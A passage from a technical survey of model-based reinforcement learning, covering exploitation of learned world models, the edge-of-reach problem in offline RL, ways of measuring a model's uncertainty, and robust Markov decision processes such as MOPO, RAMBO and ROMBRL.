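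The test covers one task, with three trained agents and ten episodes each. The agents' average return was only 147 out of a possible 1,000, so the result provides little evidence about the predictions for highly successful behaviour. The planner also considers very few candidates, which gives it fewer chances to find an overestimate. When Spieler and Behnke used their method with TD-MPC2, it evaluated the world model 15 times per action, compared with 9,216 for the planner it replaced.

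In the same paper, longer horizons and more gradient steps sometimes lowered real performance, which fits the idea that heavier optimization finds errors in the model. Spieler and Behnke think an inaccurate model may be the cause.

They also studied Dog Run, a simulated-dog task with 38 action dimensions, using BMPC, an agent based on TD-MPC2. Episodes with larger errors in predicted value tended to have lower returns. The rank correlation was −0.74 when the learned policy acted alone, −0.66 with the standard planner and −0.59 with Dream-MPC. The researchers suggest that replanning reduces the harm from such errors, and that Dream-MPC avoids some of them by staying close to the policy's usual actions. These planners simulate only three steps and use a learned value function to estimate the rest of the return, so a prediction can be wrong even if every simulated transition is right.

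### Collapse with the true dynamics

*The Edge-of-Reach Problem in Offline Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Sims, Lu and colleagues, 2024) tested whether errors of this kind could explain failures that researchers have attributed to the transition model. The standard offline methods train a policy and a value function on short rollouts like MBPO's, starting from states in a fixed dataset. They also subtract a penalty where the model is uncertain, to discourage the policy from exploiting the model's errors. To remove model error, Sims and colleagues replaced the learned model with the simulator that had produced the data and left the rest of the procedure unchanged.

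A perfect model has no uncertainty, so the penalties become zero and the standard methods become identical. If model error were the only problem, performance should have stayed the same or improved. The table shows scores on datasets from three simulated robots, with 100 being roughly expert level. MOBILE was the strongest earlier method, and RAVL is the researchers' own method.

| Robot and data source | MOBILE, learned model | MOBILE, true dynamics | RAVL, true dynamics |
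|---|---|---|---|
| HalfCheetah, medium | 74.6 | 72.2 | 76.4 |
| HalfCheetah, mixed | 71.7 | 72.2 | 77.3 |
| HalfCheetah, medium and expert | 108.2 | 84.9 | 109.3 |
| Hopper, medium | 106.6 | 17.2 | 101.6 |
| Hopper, mixed | 103.9 | 71.5 | 101.1 |
| Hopper, medium and expert | 112.6 | 6.1 | 107.2 |
| Walker2d, medium | 87.7 | 7.2 | 101.2 |
| Walker2d, mixed | 89.9 | 7.9 | 86.4 |
| Walker2d, medium and expert | 115.2 | 7.7 | 103.5 |

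With the true dynamics, MOBILE's score collapsed on five of the nine datasets and fell by about a third on Hopper's mixed data. MOBILE mostly kept its score on HalfCheetah.

Sims and colleagues trace the collapse to the ends of the rollouts. The value function $Q(s,a)$ estimates the return from taking action $a$ in state $s$, and each update moves it toward

$$r+\gamma\,Q(s',\pi(s')),$$

where $s'$ is the next state. Suppose a robot moves along a corridor by up to one metre per step, the dataset covers the first 10 metres, and rollouts last five steps. The robot can reach the 15-metre mark only on the last step of a rollout, so the mark appears in the training data as a next state but never as a starting point for another action. Training uses the value at 15 metres to update the value at 14, but never checks the value at 15 against what happens next. Sims and colleagues call such states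 edge-of-reach.

If the network's initial value at 15 metres is 50 too high, its value at 10 metres becomes about $0.99^5\times50$, or 48, too high, and the policy heads for the far end of the corridor. The error can also grow, because a network that raises its value at 14 metres usually raises its value at 15 as well. Suppose its value at 15 metres is always 2% above its value at 14, and there are no rewards nearby. Each full update then multiplies the value at 14 by $0.99\times1.02$, or 1.0098. After 2,000 updates, that value is about 300 million times as large.

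Sims and colleagues observed this in a two-dimensional test environment with known dynamics. The agent improved at first, then began to aim for states it had not visited, and finally ignored the reward and headed for an arbitrary edge-of-reach state. When they supplied the correct values at only the edge-of-reach states, which were 0.4% of the states sampled in training, the agent learned the task.

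They also used the size of the rewards to rule out model error as the cause of the exploding values on the robot tasks. Without a penalty, the learned values rose above $10^{10}$. At $\gamma=0.99$ a return is at most 100 times the largest reward, so to produce such values the model would have had to predict rewards of around $10^8$ per step. The learned models predicted rewards between about 2 and 5, close to the true ones.

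| Dataset | Average reward in the model | Average true reward |
|---|---|---|
| HalfCheetah, medium | 4.89 | 5.01 |
| Hopper, mixed | 2.37 | 2.44 |
| Walker2d, medium and expert | 3.96 | 3.96 |

RAVL, the proposed fix, trains several value networks, usually ten, and uses the lowest of their estimates in every update:

$$Q^n(s,a)\leftarrow r+\gamma\min_i Q^i(s',\pi(s')).$$

The networks' estimates tend to be similar where training has corrected them and to differ at edge-of-reach states, so taking the minimum lowers the value mainly at those states. RAVL has no penalty for uncertainty about the dynamics, yet it roughly matched the best earlier methods with learned models and also worked with the true dynamics. Much longer rollouts might also help, because they leave fewer edge-of-reach states.

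### What the edge-of-reach problem explains

The edge-of-reach problem explains exploding values in methods that train a value function on short rollouts from a fixed set of states. It also suggests that uncertainty penalties have often worked for an unintended reason. Models tend to be more uncertain far from the data, where edge-of-reach states also tend to lie. On three datasets, Sims and colleagues found moderate correlations, from 0.27 to 0.49, between an older method's penalty and the disagreement among RAVL's value networks, so the two measures do not identify exactly the same states.

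The selection bias is the same as with the ten routes. Training the policy favors whatever the program has overestimated, and no new data are collected to correct the overestimate. But here the overestimate is in the value function, so a better transition model does not remove it.

Other failures don't fit this explanation. The robot that trusts a perfect record of three trips has no learned value function. Ha and Schmidhuber's agent didn't have one either. They scored it on how long it survived in whole simulated games, so the missing fireballs were an error in the model itself. A planner that drives through a wall because its data contain no collisions also fails because of a model error. The reward-size argument doesn't rule out smaller model errors on the robot tasks, since a few wrong transitions could take away much of a policy's real return without making any predicted value impossibly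 large.

Sims and colleagues say that model error matters little on their main benchmark because the learned models there are very accurate, but that the two problems may occur together in other environments. Consistent with this, when they added RAVL to an agent that learns in a latent world model and tested it on image-based tasks, the agent did better if they kept the penalty for uncertainty about the dynamics.

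## Measuring what the model does not know

To penalise or avoid unreliable predictions, a planner needs a number for each prediction that is high where the model is likely to be wrong. A single maximum-likelihood fit does not provide this number, but a distribution over models would, and in small problems that distribution can be computed exactly with Bayes' rule.

### Exact posteriors

For a table of counts, the designer starts with a Dirichlet distribution over the outcome probabilities of each state-action pair. Its parameters $\alpha_i$ act like imaginary earlier observations. After $N_i$ real observations of outcome $i$, the posterior is another Dirichlet distribution, with parameters $\alpha_i+N_i$. If $A$ is the sum of the $\alpha_i$ and $N$ is the number of real observations, the expected probability of outcome $i$ and its variance are

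$$P_i=\frac{\alpha_i+N_i}{A+N},\qquad \mathrm{Var}_i=\frac{P_i(1-P_i)}{A+N+1}.$$

For the delivery robot, a prior worth one imaginary arrival and one imaginary failure on each route gives these results:

| Route | Arrivals | Expected chance | Standard deviation | Prior's share, $A/(A+N)$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Long | 80 of 100 | 0.79 | 0.04 | 0.02 |
| Short | 3 of 3 | 0.80 | 0.16 | 0.40 |
| Third | no trips | 0.50 | 0.29 | 1.00 |

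The long and short routes now have almost the same expected chance, but the estimate for the short route is four times as uncertain. The last column shows how much of each prediction comes from the prior instead of the data. Wen, Xu and colleagues (2026) call this share "doubt" in *Lucid Dreaming for World Models* and point out that it equals 1 for any untried state-action pair, however often the state and the action have occurred separately.

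A table learns nothing about one pair from similar pairs, whereas a Gaussian process does. Berger and colleagues list Gaussian processes among the early transition models and cite PILCO, a 2011 method by Deisenroth and Rasmussen. The designer chooses a kernel $k(x,x')$, which specifies how strongly the outputs at two inputs should be correlated. With observations at $n$ inputs, the posterior variance at a new input $x$ is

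$$k(x,x)-\mathbf{k}_x^\top(\mathbf{K}+\sigma^2 I)^{-1}\mathbf{k}_x,$$

where $\mathbf{K}$ holds the kernel values between observed inputs, $\mathbf{k}_x$ those between $x$ and the observed inputs, and $\sigma^2$ is the noise variance. Suppose there is one observation, the prior standard deviation is 1, $\sigma^2=0.01$, and the kernel is $e^{-d^2/2\ell^2}$ for inputs a distance $d$ apart. The posterior standard deviation is 0.10 at the observed input, 0.80 at a distance of $\ell$ and almost exactly 1 at $3\ell$.

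With the kernel and noise level fixed, this variance depends on where the observations lie, not on their outcomes. If the designer chooses a kernel that makes motion vary smoothly over hundreds of metres, the variance will be low over the last stretch of the vehicle's track, but the model will still fail to predict the wall. The matrix $\mathbf{K}$ has $n^2$ entries, or $4\times10^{14}$ for the 20 million frames in Hansen and Wang's dataset, so large problems need approximations.

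### Ensembles and disagreement

The exact posterior over a neural network's weights can't be computed in practice, so designers usually train several networks and treat them as rough samples from it. In *Bootstrapped model learning and error correction for planning with uncertainty* (Ovalle and Lucas, 2020), the ensemble members are separate output heads on a shared network, and each recorded transition is used to train each head with probability one half. This is a version of the bootstrap, a statistical method that refits an estimate on random resamples of the data to see how much it varies. Random starting weights add to the variation between heads.

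Suppose member $k$ of an ensemble predicts a next state with mean $\mu_k$ and variance $\sigma_k^2$. If a program picks one of the $K$ members at random and samples from its prediction, the variance of the result is

$$\frac1K\sum_k\sigma_k^2\;+\;\frac1K\sum_k(\mu_k-\bar\mu)^2,$$

where $\bar\mu$ is the average of the means. The average of the $\sigma_k^2$ estimates the environment's randomness, and the spread of the means is the disagreement. For the vehicle at 40 metres, five models might predict 49.9, 50, 50, 50 and 50.1 metres, a standard deviation of 6 centimetres. At 95 metres, where they have no data, they might predict 96, 100, 104, 105 and 110, a standard deviation of 4.7 metres.

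*Adaptive Rollout Truncation Based on Epistemic Uncertainty* (2026) computes this variance across five heads. It also tests Monte Carlo dropout, which runs one network ten times with random units switched off and measures how much the predictions vary. Other researchers compare the ensemble members' whole predicted distributions instead of just their means.

Resampling alone can understate uncertainty where data are scarce. Every resample of the short route's three arrivals contains three arrivals, so every member estimates the chance of arrival at 1.00 and the members do not disagree. On the long route, the estimates have a standard deviation of 0.04, so the better-known route appears less certain. Ovalle and Lucas note that the bootstrap has no mechanism for uncertainty beyond the observed data and that random starting weights partly make up for this.

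Starting weights help only if training leaves their differences in place. The vehicle's bumper sensor never changed in the training data, so separately trained models keep different random weights for it and disagree about what happens on contact. With weight decay, however, they all come to agree, wrongly, that hitting the wall has no effect. Randomised prior functions are one remedy. Each member's prediction becomes

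$$f_k(s,a)+\beta\,p_k(s,a),$$

where $p_k$ is a random network that training never changes and $\beta$ sets its influence. Where there are data, $f_k$ learns to cancel $p_k$. Elsewhere the random networks keep the members apart.

### Models that agree and are wrong

If the true next state is $y$, the members' average squared error splits into two parts:

$$\frac1K\sum_k(\mu_k-y)^2=(\bar\mu-y)^2+\frac1K\sum_k(\mu_k-\bar\mu)^2.$$

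A program can compute the disagreement without knowing $y$, but it needs $y$ to compute the error of the average, $(\bar\mu-y)^2$. That error can be large even when the members agree, because every member is a maximum-likelihood fit to much the same data, usually with the same architecture. For the robot that swerves left or right around a pillar, five single-Gaussian models would all centre their predictions on the pillar. More data would make them agree more closely without moving their predictions away from the pillar.

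In *Right Ranking, Wrong Scale*, Singh (2026) compared ensemble disagreement with actual prediction error in RWM-U, a published world model of a four-legged robot that Li, Krause and Hutter built with an ensemble of five. Disagreement ranked the errors well, with a rank correlation of 0.90 over 100-step rollouts, but it was far too small as an estimate of their size. If the errors were Gaussian with a standard deviation equal to the disagreement, 68% of them would be smaller than the disagreement. In fact, 16% were smaller for a single step and 4.6% over 100 steps.

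The five members share 89% of each member's parameters. When Singh rebuilt the model with five separate networks, the ratio of error to disagreement over 100 steps halved. That test covered only four trajectories, and the separate networks also had 3.5 times as many parameters in total. RWM-U's code also feeds the members' average prediction back to all of them at every step, so their differences never build up. When Singh let each member continue from its own predictions, the share of errors smaller than the disagreement rose from 4.6% to 33%.

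The disagreement had to be multiplied by 6.6 at one step and by 42 over 368 steps, so a constant correction would not work. A separate correction for each rollout length brought the share close to 68%, but large errors were still more common than a Gaussian would predict. Such corrections gave mixed results on recordings that a model had not been trained on.

Singh also found that the members' own predicted variances were far too small. Li and colleagues had taken the low values as a sign that the environment had little randomness. But the code draws a sample from each predicted Gaussian and minimises its squared distance from the recorded outcome, which on average is

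$$(\mu-y)^2+\sigma^2.$$

This loss is lowest at $\sigma=0$, however random the environment is. On synthetic data with known noise, it produced standard deviations 22 times too small, while the Gaussian likelihood recovered the correct noise level to within 2%. The tests cover one robot with one gait, and Singh did not train any policies, so they don't show how much the errors in scale would harm a policy.

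### Signals from a single generative model

Training several large video models takes a lot of compute, so some researchers look for signs of uncertainty in a single model. A diffusion model generates video by gradually removing noise, and *StressDream* (2026) notes that the initial noise determines all the variation in its output. A designer can therefore generate several futures from different random seeds and compare them. *Self-Refining Video Sampling* (2026) describes related methods that compute the variance across repeated passes through the network, typically five per denoising step.

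Variation across seeds measures the randomness that the model predicts. In a deterministic environment, any predicted randomness is a sign of error, which may be why this signal worked for Hansen and Wang. The signal can mislead in a random environment. For example, a model fitted to the delivery robot's records would generate an arrival every time on the short route and both arrivals and failures on the long one, so the short route would look certain.

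Another option is to train a separate network to judge the predictions. C3, the method in *World Models That Know When They Don't Know* (2025), highlights the parts of a generated video that are probably wrong, including when the input is unlike the training data. According to *MEND* (Alrasheed, Yazdan Parast and colleagues, 2026), C3 learns to do this from examples with known accuracy.

MEND itself doesn't need such examples. Alrasheed and colleagues add noise to the latent representations of real next states and train a network to point back toward the originals. At test time, a prediction that the network would move a long way is probably impossible. In two simulated navigation tasks, the chance that an impossible prediction received a higher score than a valid one was up to 0.80. The main version ignores the action, so it can miss a prediction that shows a possible scene but the wrong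 result of the action.

### Rollouts that drift to familiar states

Disagreement describes a single prediction, but a planner needs an estimate of how far a whole rollout has departed from reality. Berger and colleagues tested whether disagreement can provide that estimate in Dreamer-style models. They trained agents on four simulated control tasks (Cartpole Swingup, Cheetah Run, Hopper Hop and Walker Run), with five random seeds per task and a million environment steps per run. They tried both Gaussian and categorical latent states.

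Alongside each world model, the researchers trained an ensemble of five networks to predict the next latent state by Gaussian maximum likelihood. For each run, they chose ten starting states with low ensemble disagreement and ten with high disagreement, then generated ten 50-step rollouts from each state. They added a decoder to convert the latent states into body positions. To measure the error, they replayed the same actions in the simulator and compared the positions.

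In rollouts from familiar starting states, the error grew while disagreement stayed low. In rollouts from unfamiliar ones, disagreement started high but soon fell to the same low level, while the error kept growing. Some fall was likely in any case, because the researchers had picked these states for their high disagreement. That selection can't explain why disagreement stayed low as the error grew in rollouts from familiar states.

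For comparison, the researchers used the real images to correct the latent state before every prediction. With this correction, predictions from familiar starting points stayed accurate, and the error from unfamiliar ones started high but fell. One-step predictions were therefore fairly good, and the problem came from feeding them back into the model.

Berger and colleagues suggest that familiar latent states act as attractors. Suppose a simulated runner stumbles into an unusual posture, and the model wrongly predicts that it recovers and runs on. The five networks agree on the next prediction and every later one, because they start from normal running, which is common in the training data. In the simulator, the same actions leave the runner on the ground. Disagreement indicates how uncertain the model is about what follows from the imagined state, but not whether the real system would be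 in that state.

Models of physical state tend to fail more visibly. The researchers examined an ensemble that predicts the joint positions and velocities of the two-legged runner HalfCheetah. From an unfamiliar start, its rollout became unstable instead of returning to normal running, and such instability usually comes with high disagreement among the ensemble's members. The comparison covers one ensemble on one task, and the evidence for attractors comes from two-dimensional plots of the rollouts, which the researchers call qualitative.

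In rollouts from 1,000 random starts per run, the latent models also predicted systematically higher rewards than the simulator gave for the same actions. When real images were used to correct the rollouts, the predictions were accurate. A likely reason for the overestimates is that a trained agent does well in most of its familiar states, so a rollout that drifts toward them also drifts toward high rewards. A penalty based on disagreement would do little to stop this. Berger and colleagues suspect that the cause is how these models learn their latent states, and that better uncertainty estimates alone cannot remove it.

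Vakalis (2026), in *The Intervention Gap in Latent World Models*, found a related limit in models of a different design. Five predictors built on the same fixed image encoder simulated a running robot. The rank correlation between their disagreement and their error was 0.68 when the actions came from a trained policy, but only 0.03 when the actions were random. The predictions moved toward the training data, which is consistent with an attractor, but the results did not meet all the criteria Vakalis had set in advance for identifying one.

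Disagreement was nevertheless the best signal Vakalis transferred to other models. Its correlation with error was 0.78 for TD-MPC2 and 0.42 for LeWorldModel. Combining it with a measure of distance from the training data had helped on the original models, but here it lowered the correlations to 0.76 and 0.39.

### Building doubt into the transition

Wen and colleagues attach a measure of evidence to each transition in their Lucid World Model, or LucidWM. It applies to models with categorical latent states. DreamerV3, for example, mixes 1% of a uniform distribution into every prediction. LucidWM lets that share vary:

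$$P_i=(1-u)\,\hat p_i+\frac{u}{K},\qquad u=\frac{W}{W+S}.$$

$K$ is the number of outcomes and $W$ is the weight of the prior, usually 2. The network's outputs, converted to positive numbers, are the amounts of evidence for each outcome. $S$ is their total and $\hat p_i$ is outcome $i$'s share of it. The doubt $u$ is the prior's share from the Dirichlet calculation, with learned evidence in place of counts. With $W = 2$, DreamerV3's fixed 1% is equivalent to assuming 198 observations for every transition, including those absent from its training data.

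Maximum likelihood alone cannot determine the total evidence $S$. If three outcomes have occurred 6, 2 and 0 times, then $S=8$, the doubt is 0.2, and the predicted probabilities are about 0.67, 0.27 and 0.07. Dividing 198 units of evidence among the outcomes in different proportions can give exactly the same probabilities, and therefore the same likelihood, but with a doubt of 0.01. Wen and colleagues add a penalty that pulls the evidence toward zero. The evidence stays higher for recorded transitions, because the model needs it to predict them confidently, but should shrink for other transitions.

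LucidWM then multiplies the trust in successive steps, where trust is $1-u$ rescaled so that the minimum doubt of 0.01 gives full trust. If steps 3 and 4 of a rollout each have a doubt of 0.40 and the rest have 0.01, trust falls to 0.61 and then to 0.37, and stays there. A rollout therefore does not regain trust by drifting back to familiar states. This addresses the problem Berger and colleagues found, provided that doubt rises when the rollout first goes wrong. During training, lower trust makes the agent rely less on later imagined rewards and more on its value function.

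The researchers compared LucidWM with 17 other measures on four world models. In one test, they opened a maze room that had been closed during training. The table gives the chance that a view of the new room scored as less familiar than a view of the old maze. Guessing would give 0.5.

| World model | LucidWM | Entropy of the prediction | Disagreement of five transition heads | Variation across three samples |
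|---|---|---|---|---|
| DreamerV3 | 0.77 | 0.31 | 0.33 | 0.21 |
| R2-Dreamer | 0.83 | 0.36 | 0.33 | 0.41 |
| EMERALD | 0.96 | 0.40 | 0.83 | 0.26 |
| OC-STORM | 0.82 | 0.75 | 0.59 | 0.24 |

Three separately trained DreamerV3 models scored only 0.21. The new room's walls looked familiar, so the models made confident predictions about it, and many of the measures rated it more familiar than the rest of the maze.

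In another test, random actions gradually replaced the real ones during imagined rollouts. LucidWM's measure of doubt rose by a larger factor than the other measures in all 16 combinations of model and task, with factors ranging from 1.15 to 5.62. This factor is a poor way to compare measures because it depends on their scales. A measure that was always 10 in familiar situations and 11 in unfamiliar ones would separate them perfectly but rise by a factor of only 1.1.

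Wen and colleagues tested more directly whether trust identifies bad predictions by discarding the least trusted fifth of imagined steps at each rollout depth. This reduced the average error by 11.0% over ten runs, compared with 3.6% when they chose which steps to discard by entropy. They did not include ensembles in this comparison. Using trust to choose among eight imagined futures also reduced deaths in Crafter, a survival game, from 4.08 to 3.80 per 1,000 steps over 50 seeds.

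LucidWM's doubt can stay high in random environments even when the model has plenty of data. The paper's analysis of the tabular case shows that training gives each state-action pair the highest doubt compatible with its prediction, which is $K$ times the smallest predicted probability. A fair coin therefore gets a doubt of 1 even after a million tosses. With the penalty weight from the paper's example, the same analysis gives the delivery robot's long route a doubt of 0.41 after a hundred trips and its short route 0.45 after three. Counting gives 0.02 and 0.40, so LucidWM's measure loses most of the difference between the routes. Tests on simulated robots with deterministic physics are unlikely to reveal this problem.

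### Another reason that ensembles help

Zheng and colleagues (2023), in *Is Model Ensemble Necessary?*, questioned whether ensembles improve policies by representing uncertainty. They trained MBPO, which generates short rollouts from real states, with four kinds of model on a simulated humanoid. An ensemble of seven probabilistic networks gave much better policies than a single deterministic network, although their state predictions had similar squared errors.

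The main difference was in the value function. MBPO picks an ensemble member at random for each simulated step and samples from its prediction, so the next states vary slightly. Training on these varied states makes the value function smoother, so its output changes less between nearby states. A small error in the predicted state then causes less error in the predicted return, as in the earlier bound for deterministic models.

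Zheng and colleagues tested this explanation by using a single deterministic model and smoothing the value function directly. Their method searches near each training state for one where the estimated value differs sharply, and penalises the difference. It matched or beat the ensemble on five simulated robots, with eight seeds each. On the humanoid, it reached the ensemble's final performance with about 60% as many environment steps. Training on the simulated walker took 45 hours, compared with 60 for the ensemble and 30 for an unmodified single model.

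Too much smoothing prevents the value function from representing real differences between states. A second method, which limited how quickly the value function could change anywhere, helped little on the three harder tasks. The successful penalty applies only around states in the training data.

Later results support part of this argument. RAVL, which changes only the value function, roughly matched methods that penalise uncertainty about the dynamics, and DOSER did not noticeably improve when it rejected actions on which its networks disagreed. But Singh and Vakalis both found that disagreement is informative about prediction errors, though neither tested whether using it improves policies.

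The 2023 experiments also took place online, where an agent can collect new data to correct its larger mistakes. Smoothing makes a centimetre's error in position less harmful, but it does not flag a prediction that a vehicle will drive through a wall. Zheng and colleagues acknowledge that removing the ensemble also removes the uncertainty estimates that many other methods use, and that a single model would need a new way to produce them.

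## Planning for the worst plausible model

Even when a designer can tell which predictions are unreliable, the planner needs a rule for acting on them. A cautious rule is to score each policy by its return in the worst model that the data have not ruled out, then pick the policy with the best score:

$$\max_\pi\;\min_{P\in\mathcal U}\;J(\pi,P).$$

Here $J(\pi,P)$ is the return of policy $\pi$ when the transitions follow $P$, and $\mathcal U$ is the uncertainty set, the models judged consistent with the data. Researchers call this kind of problem a robust Markov decision process. Satia and Lave studied such problems in 1973, according to *Robust Markov Decision Process* (2018), and in 2005 Iyengar and, separately, Nilim and El Ghaoui developed the version that most later work builds on.

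If the true model is in the set, the chosen policy's true return is at least as high as the worst-case return the planner computed. *Robust Markov Decision Processes* (Wiesemann, Kuhn and Rustem, 2013) therefore derives the set as a confidence region from a recorded history of the process. If sets built this way contain the true model 95% of the time, the computed return is a lower bound on the true return at least 95% of the time.

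Designers commonly centre the set on the maximum-likelihood estimate. *Robustness in Markov Decision Problems with Uncertain Transition Matrices*, by Nilim and El Ghaoui, describes the classical choice, a likelihood region, which contains every model whose log-likelihood is within a chosen distance of the maximum. For a single unknown probability, the conventional 95% region allows a drop of 1.92, slightly less than the drop of 2 in the earlier delivery-robot example. The worst-case chances of arrival are then 0.71 for the long route, 0.53 for the short one (the solution of $3\log p=-1.92$) and 0 for the untried one. The robust planner therefore again prefers the long route to the short one. If the true chances are 0.78 for the long route and 0.80 for the short one, this choice lowers the chance of arrival by 0.02. If the short route's true chance is 0.60, it raises the chance of arrival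 by 0.18. The short route would need six arrivals in six trips for its worst case to overtake the long route's, at 0.73.

### The robust Bellman equation

Comparing every policy in every model is impossible for all but tiny problems. The 2005 papers made the problem manageable by giving each state-action pair its own set $\mathcal U_{sa}$ of possible next-state distributions, with no restrictions linking one pair's distribution to another's. This property is called rectangularity, because the full set is a product of smaller sets, as a rectangle is a product of two intervals. Researchers often describe the minimum as the move of an imaginary opponent, "nature", who sees the policy and then picks the transitions. With a rectangular set, nature can minimize separately at every pair, and the best worst-case values satisfy

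$$V(s)=\max_a\Big[R(s,a)+\gamma\min_{p\in\,\mathcal U_{sa}}\sum_{s'}p(s')\,V(s')\Big].$$

This is the usual Bellman equation for an optimal policy with one extra minimization. The planner can start from any guess at $V$ and apply the right-hand side repeatedly. Each round multiplies the largest remaining error by at most $\gamma$. The resulting deterministic policy is optimal from every starting state. Nilim and El Ghaoui also prove that in a discounted problem with no final step, letting the transitions change over time does not make the worst case any worse.

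The robot is about to either reach one of two loading bays, each worth 8, or fall down the stairs, worth 0. The estimated chance of falling is 1%, so the expected value is 7.92. If $\mathcal U_{sa}$ contains every distribution within total variation distance 0.05 of the estimate, the worst one raises the chance of falling to 6%, which lowers the expected value to 7.52.

For a likelihood region, setting the derivative of the Lagrangian to zero gives the worst distribution as

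$$p(s')=\frac{c\,f(s')}{V(s')+\nu},$$

where $f$ is the observed frequency of each outcome. Valuable outcomes become less likely and poor ones more likely. (The lowest-value outcome can receive probability even if it has never occurred.) The constants $c$ and $\nu$ make the probabilities add up to one and use up the allowed drop in likelihood, so the program only has to search over one number. Nilim and El Ghaoui do this by bisection, and conclude that robustness costs practically no extra computation in problems with finitely many states and actions.

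A likelihood region contains the distributions $p$ for which $\mathrm{KL}(f\,\|\,p)$ is small. Nilim and El Ghaoui also consider sets that limit $\mathrm{KL}(p\,\|\,q)$ instead, where $q$ is a reference distribution with no zero probabilities. Without that condition, the short route's estimate of 1.00 could serve as the reference, and any model that allows a failure would have infinite divergence. The set would then contain only the estimate itself for any finite limit, and the planner would take the short route.

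### Errors that cannot all happen at once

A rectangular set allows the worst cases of different state-action pairs to occur together, even when the data make that combination implausible. Suppose a delivery has ten legs, each on a different route that has had three arrivals in three trips. If every leg has its worst-case arrival probability of 0.53, the chance of completing the delivery is 0.17%. Under that model, the probability of the observed 30 arrivals in 30 trips would be about five in a billion.

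A joint region allows a total drop in log-likelihood of 1.92 across all ten legs. The likelihood of this record is the cube of the chance of completing the delivery, so the worst-case chance of completing it is 53%, the same as the worst case for a single leg.

Rectangularity also ignores links between actions. Grand-Clément (2026), in *Robust Markov Decision Processes*, analyses a small example that one can picture as two doors. Behind one door is a reward of 1 and behind the other is nothing. The robot doesn't know which is which, but the arrangement never changes, and the robot returns to the doors every second step. There are only two possible models. If nature picks each door's contents separately, however, it can leave both empty. With $\gamma=0.9$ the worst-case returns are:

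| What nature can choose | Policy | Worst-case return |
|---|---|---|
| Each door's contents separately | Any | 0 |
| Which one door has the reward | Pick at random every time | 2.37 |
| Which one door has the reward | Pick at random once, then use the door with the reward | 4.29 |

The two-model set still satisfies a weaker form of rectangularity, called s-rectangularity, in which nature chooses the outcomes of all the actions in a state together, but separately from its choices in other states. Grand-Clément shows that if such a set is also convex, meaning that it contains every mixture of its members, some best policy needs no memory, though it may have to pick actions at random. In the example, in one mixture each door has the reward half the time, independently of the past. Adding this model to the set makes memory useless and brings the best worst-case return back to 2.37.

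The joint set is hard to use because, for general sets, even computing the worst-case return of one fixed policy is NP-hard, so no known algorithm is fast on every case. Grand-Clément's proof, adapted from earlier work, uses a network in which only one state has a reward, and the worst-case model is the one that most delays the agent's return to that state. Under the proof's constraints, the longest delay is a tour through every state once, if the network has one. Computing the worst-case return would therefore settle whether such a tour exists, which is a well-known hard problem. Grand-Clément and Si (2024), in *Dynamic Programming-Compatible Uncertainty Sets in Robust Markov Decision Processes*, show that, in full generality, only the two rectangular kinds of set allow a solution through a Bellman equation.

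Requiring the set to contain the true model also makes planning overly cautious. A guarantee about returns needs only the weaker condition that the computed worst case is no higher than the true return. *Beyond Confidence Regions* (2019) drops the requirement and uses Bayesian inference to choose the set's size and position. It reports better policies with the same guarantees.

### Approximating the worst case with neural networks

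A neural network has no table of separate distributions to minimize over, so designers approximate the worst case. MOPO, which Yu and colleagues introduced in 2020, lowers the reward wherever the model is uncertain:

$$\tilde r(s,a)=r(s,a)-\lambda\,u(s,a),$$

where $u$ measures uncertainty, usually from the disagreement of an ensemble, and $\lambda$ sets the strength of the penalty. The robust Bellman equation helps to explain why this can work. If nature can move at most $\epsilon$ of probability, the expected next value falls by at most $\epsilon$ times the gap between the highest and lowest values. In the loading-bay example that is $0.05\times8=0.4$, so at $\gamma=0.9$ a penalty of 0.36 has the same effect as the minimization.

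The simulation lemma implies that the penalized return never exceeds the true return if the penalty at every state-action pair is at least $\gamma$ times the model's error in the expected next value. The designer usually can't check this condition because the true error is unknown. Tests with true dynamics by Sims and colleagues suggest that uncertainty penalties may also help by limiting errors in the value function.

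The choice of $\lambda$ can change which route the delivery robot takes. Suppose the robot uses the standard deviations from the exact posterior as its penalty, 0.040 for the long route and 0.163 for the short one. It switches to the long route only if $\lambda$ is above about 1.6.

MOReL, published by Kidambi and colleagues in the same year, replaces the graded penalty with a cut-off. When the ensemble's disagreement exceeds a threshold, the rollout moves to an artificial state with a low reward and stays there. A later return to familiar states therefore can't hide an early mistake that triggered the cut-off. But the method treats an action just above the threshold the same as one far above it, and an action just below the threshold receives no penalty. The artificial state also has to be worse than the real alternatives. If a robot receives a reward of −1 per step while it works and 0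 in the artificial state, the best policy in the model is to seek out unfamiliar situations.

RAMBO (Rigter and colleagues, 2022) doesn't need an uncertainty estimate. It trains the model to make the current policy do badly while still fitting the data. Qiao, Lyu and colleagues (2026), in *Model-Based Offline RL via Robust Value-Aware Model Learning*, write its objective as

$$\max_\pi\min_{\hat P}\Big\{\lambda\,J(\pi,\hat P)-\mathbb E_{(s,a,s')\sim\mathcal D}\big[\log\hat P(s'\mid s,a)\big]\Big\}.$$

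The second term is the ordinary maximum-likelihood loss. It resists changes to predictions for common transitions, resists less for rare ones and not at all for missing ones. For the delivery robot's 103 trips, with a return of 1 for arriving, here are the arrival chances that minimize the objective when the policy always takes the route in question:

| Weight $\lambda$ | Long route | Short route | Third route |
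|---|---|---|---|
| 0.0003 | 0.80 | 1.00 | 0 |
| 0.05 | 0.79 | 0.58 | 0 |
| 0.1 | 0.78 | 0.29 | 0 |

The planner would still choose the short route at the smallest weight. At the largest weight, the short route's value is far below the limit of the 95% region.

Qiao and colleagues found a similar sensitivity on simulated robots, where returns are much larger than 1. The original RAMBO experiments used a weight of 0.0003. On one HalfCheetah dataset, weights of 0, 0.0003 and 0.005 gave similar value estimates, so the adversarial term had little effect at those weights. At 0.05 and 0.1 the estimates fell without limit, and at 0.1 the gradients also exploded and training collapsed.

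### ROMBRL

ROMBRL also trains a model against the policy, but it fixes the size of the uncertainty set and adjusts the weight during training. Chen, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Policy-Driven World Model Adaptation for Robust Offline Model-based Reinforcement Learning*, define the set around the maximum-likelihood model $\hat P$ as

$$\mathcal U=\Big\{P:\;\mathbb E_{(s,a)\sim\mathcal D}\big[\mathrm{KL}\big(\hat P(\cdot\mid s,a)\,\|\,P(\cdot\mid s,a)\big)\big]\le\epsilon\Big\}.$$

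The limit applies to the average over the data, so the set is not rectangular. A model can reach the limit through a few state-action pairs alone.

#### Leader and follower

Chen and colleagues treat the problem as a Stackelberg game, in which one player commits to a move and the other responds. The policy, with parameters $\theta$, is the leader. The model, with parameters $\phi$, is the follower, and it minimizes

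$$\mathcal L=J(\theta,\phi)+\lambda\big(\text{average KL}-\epsilon\big).$$

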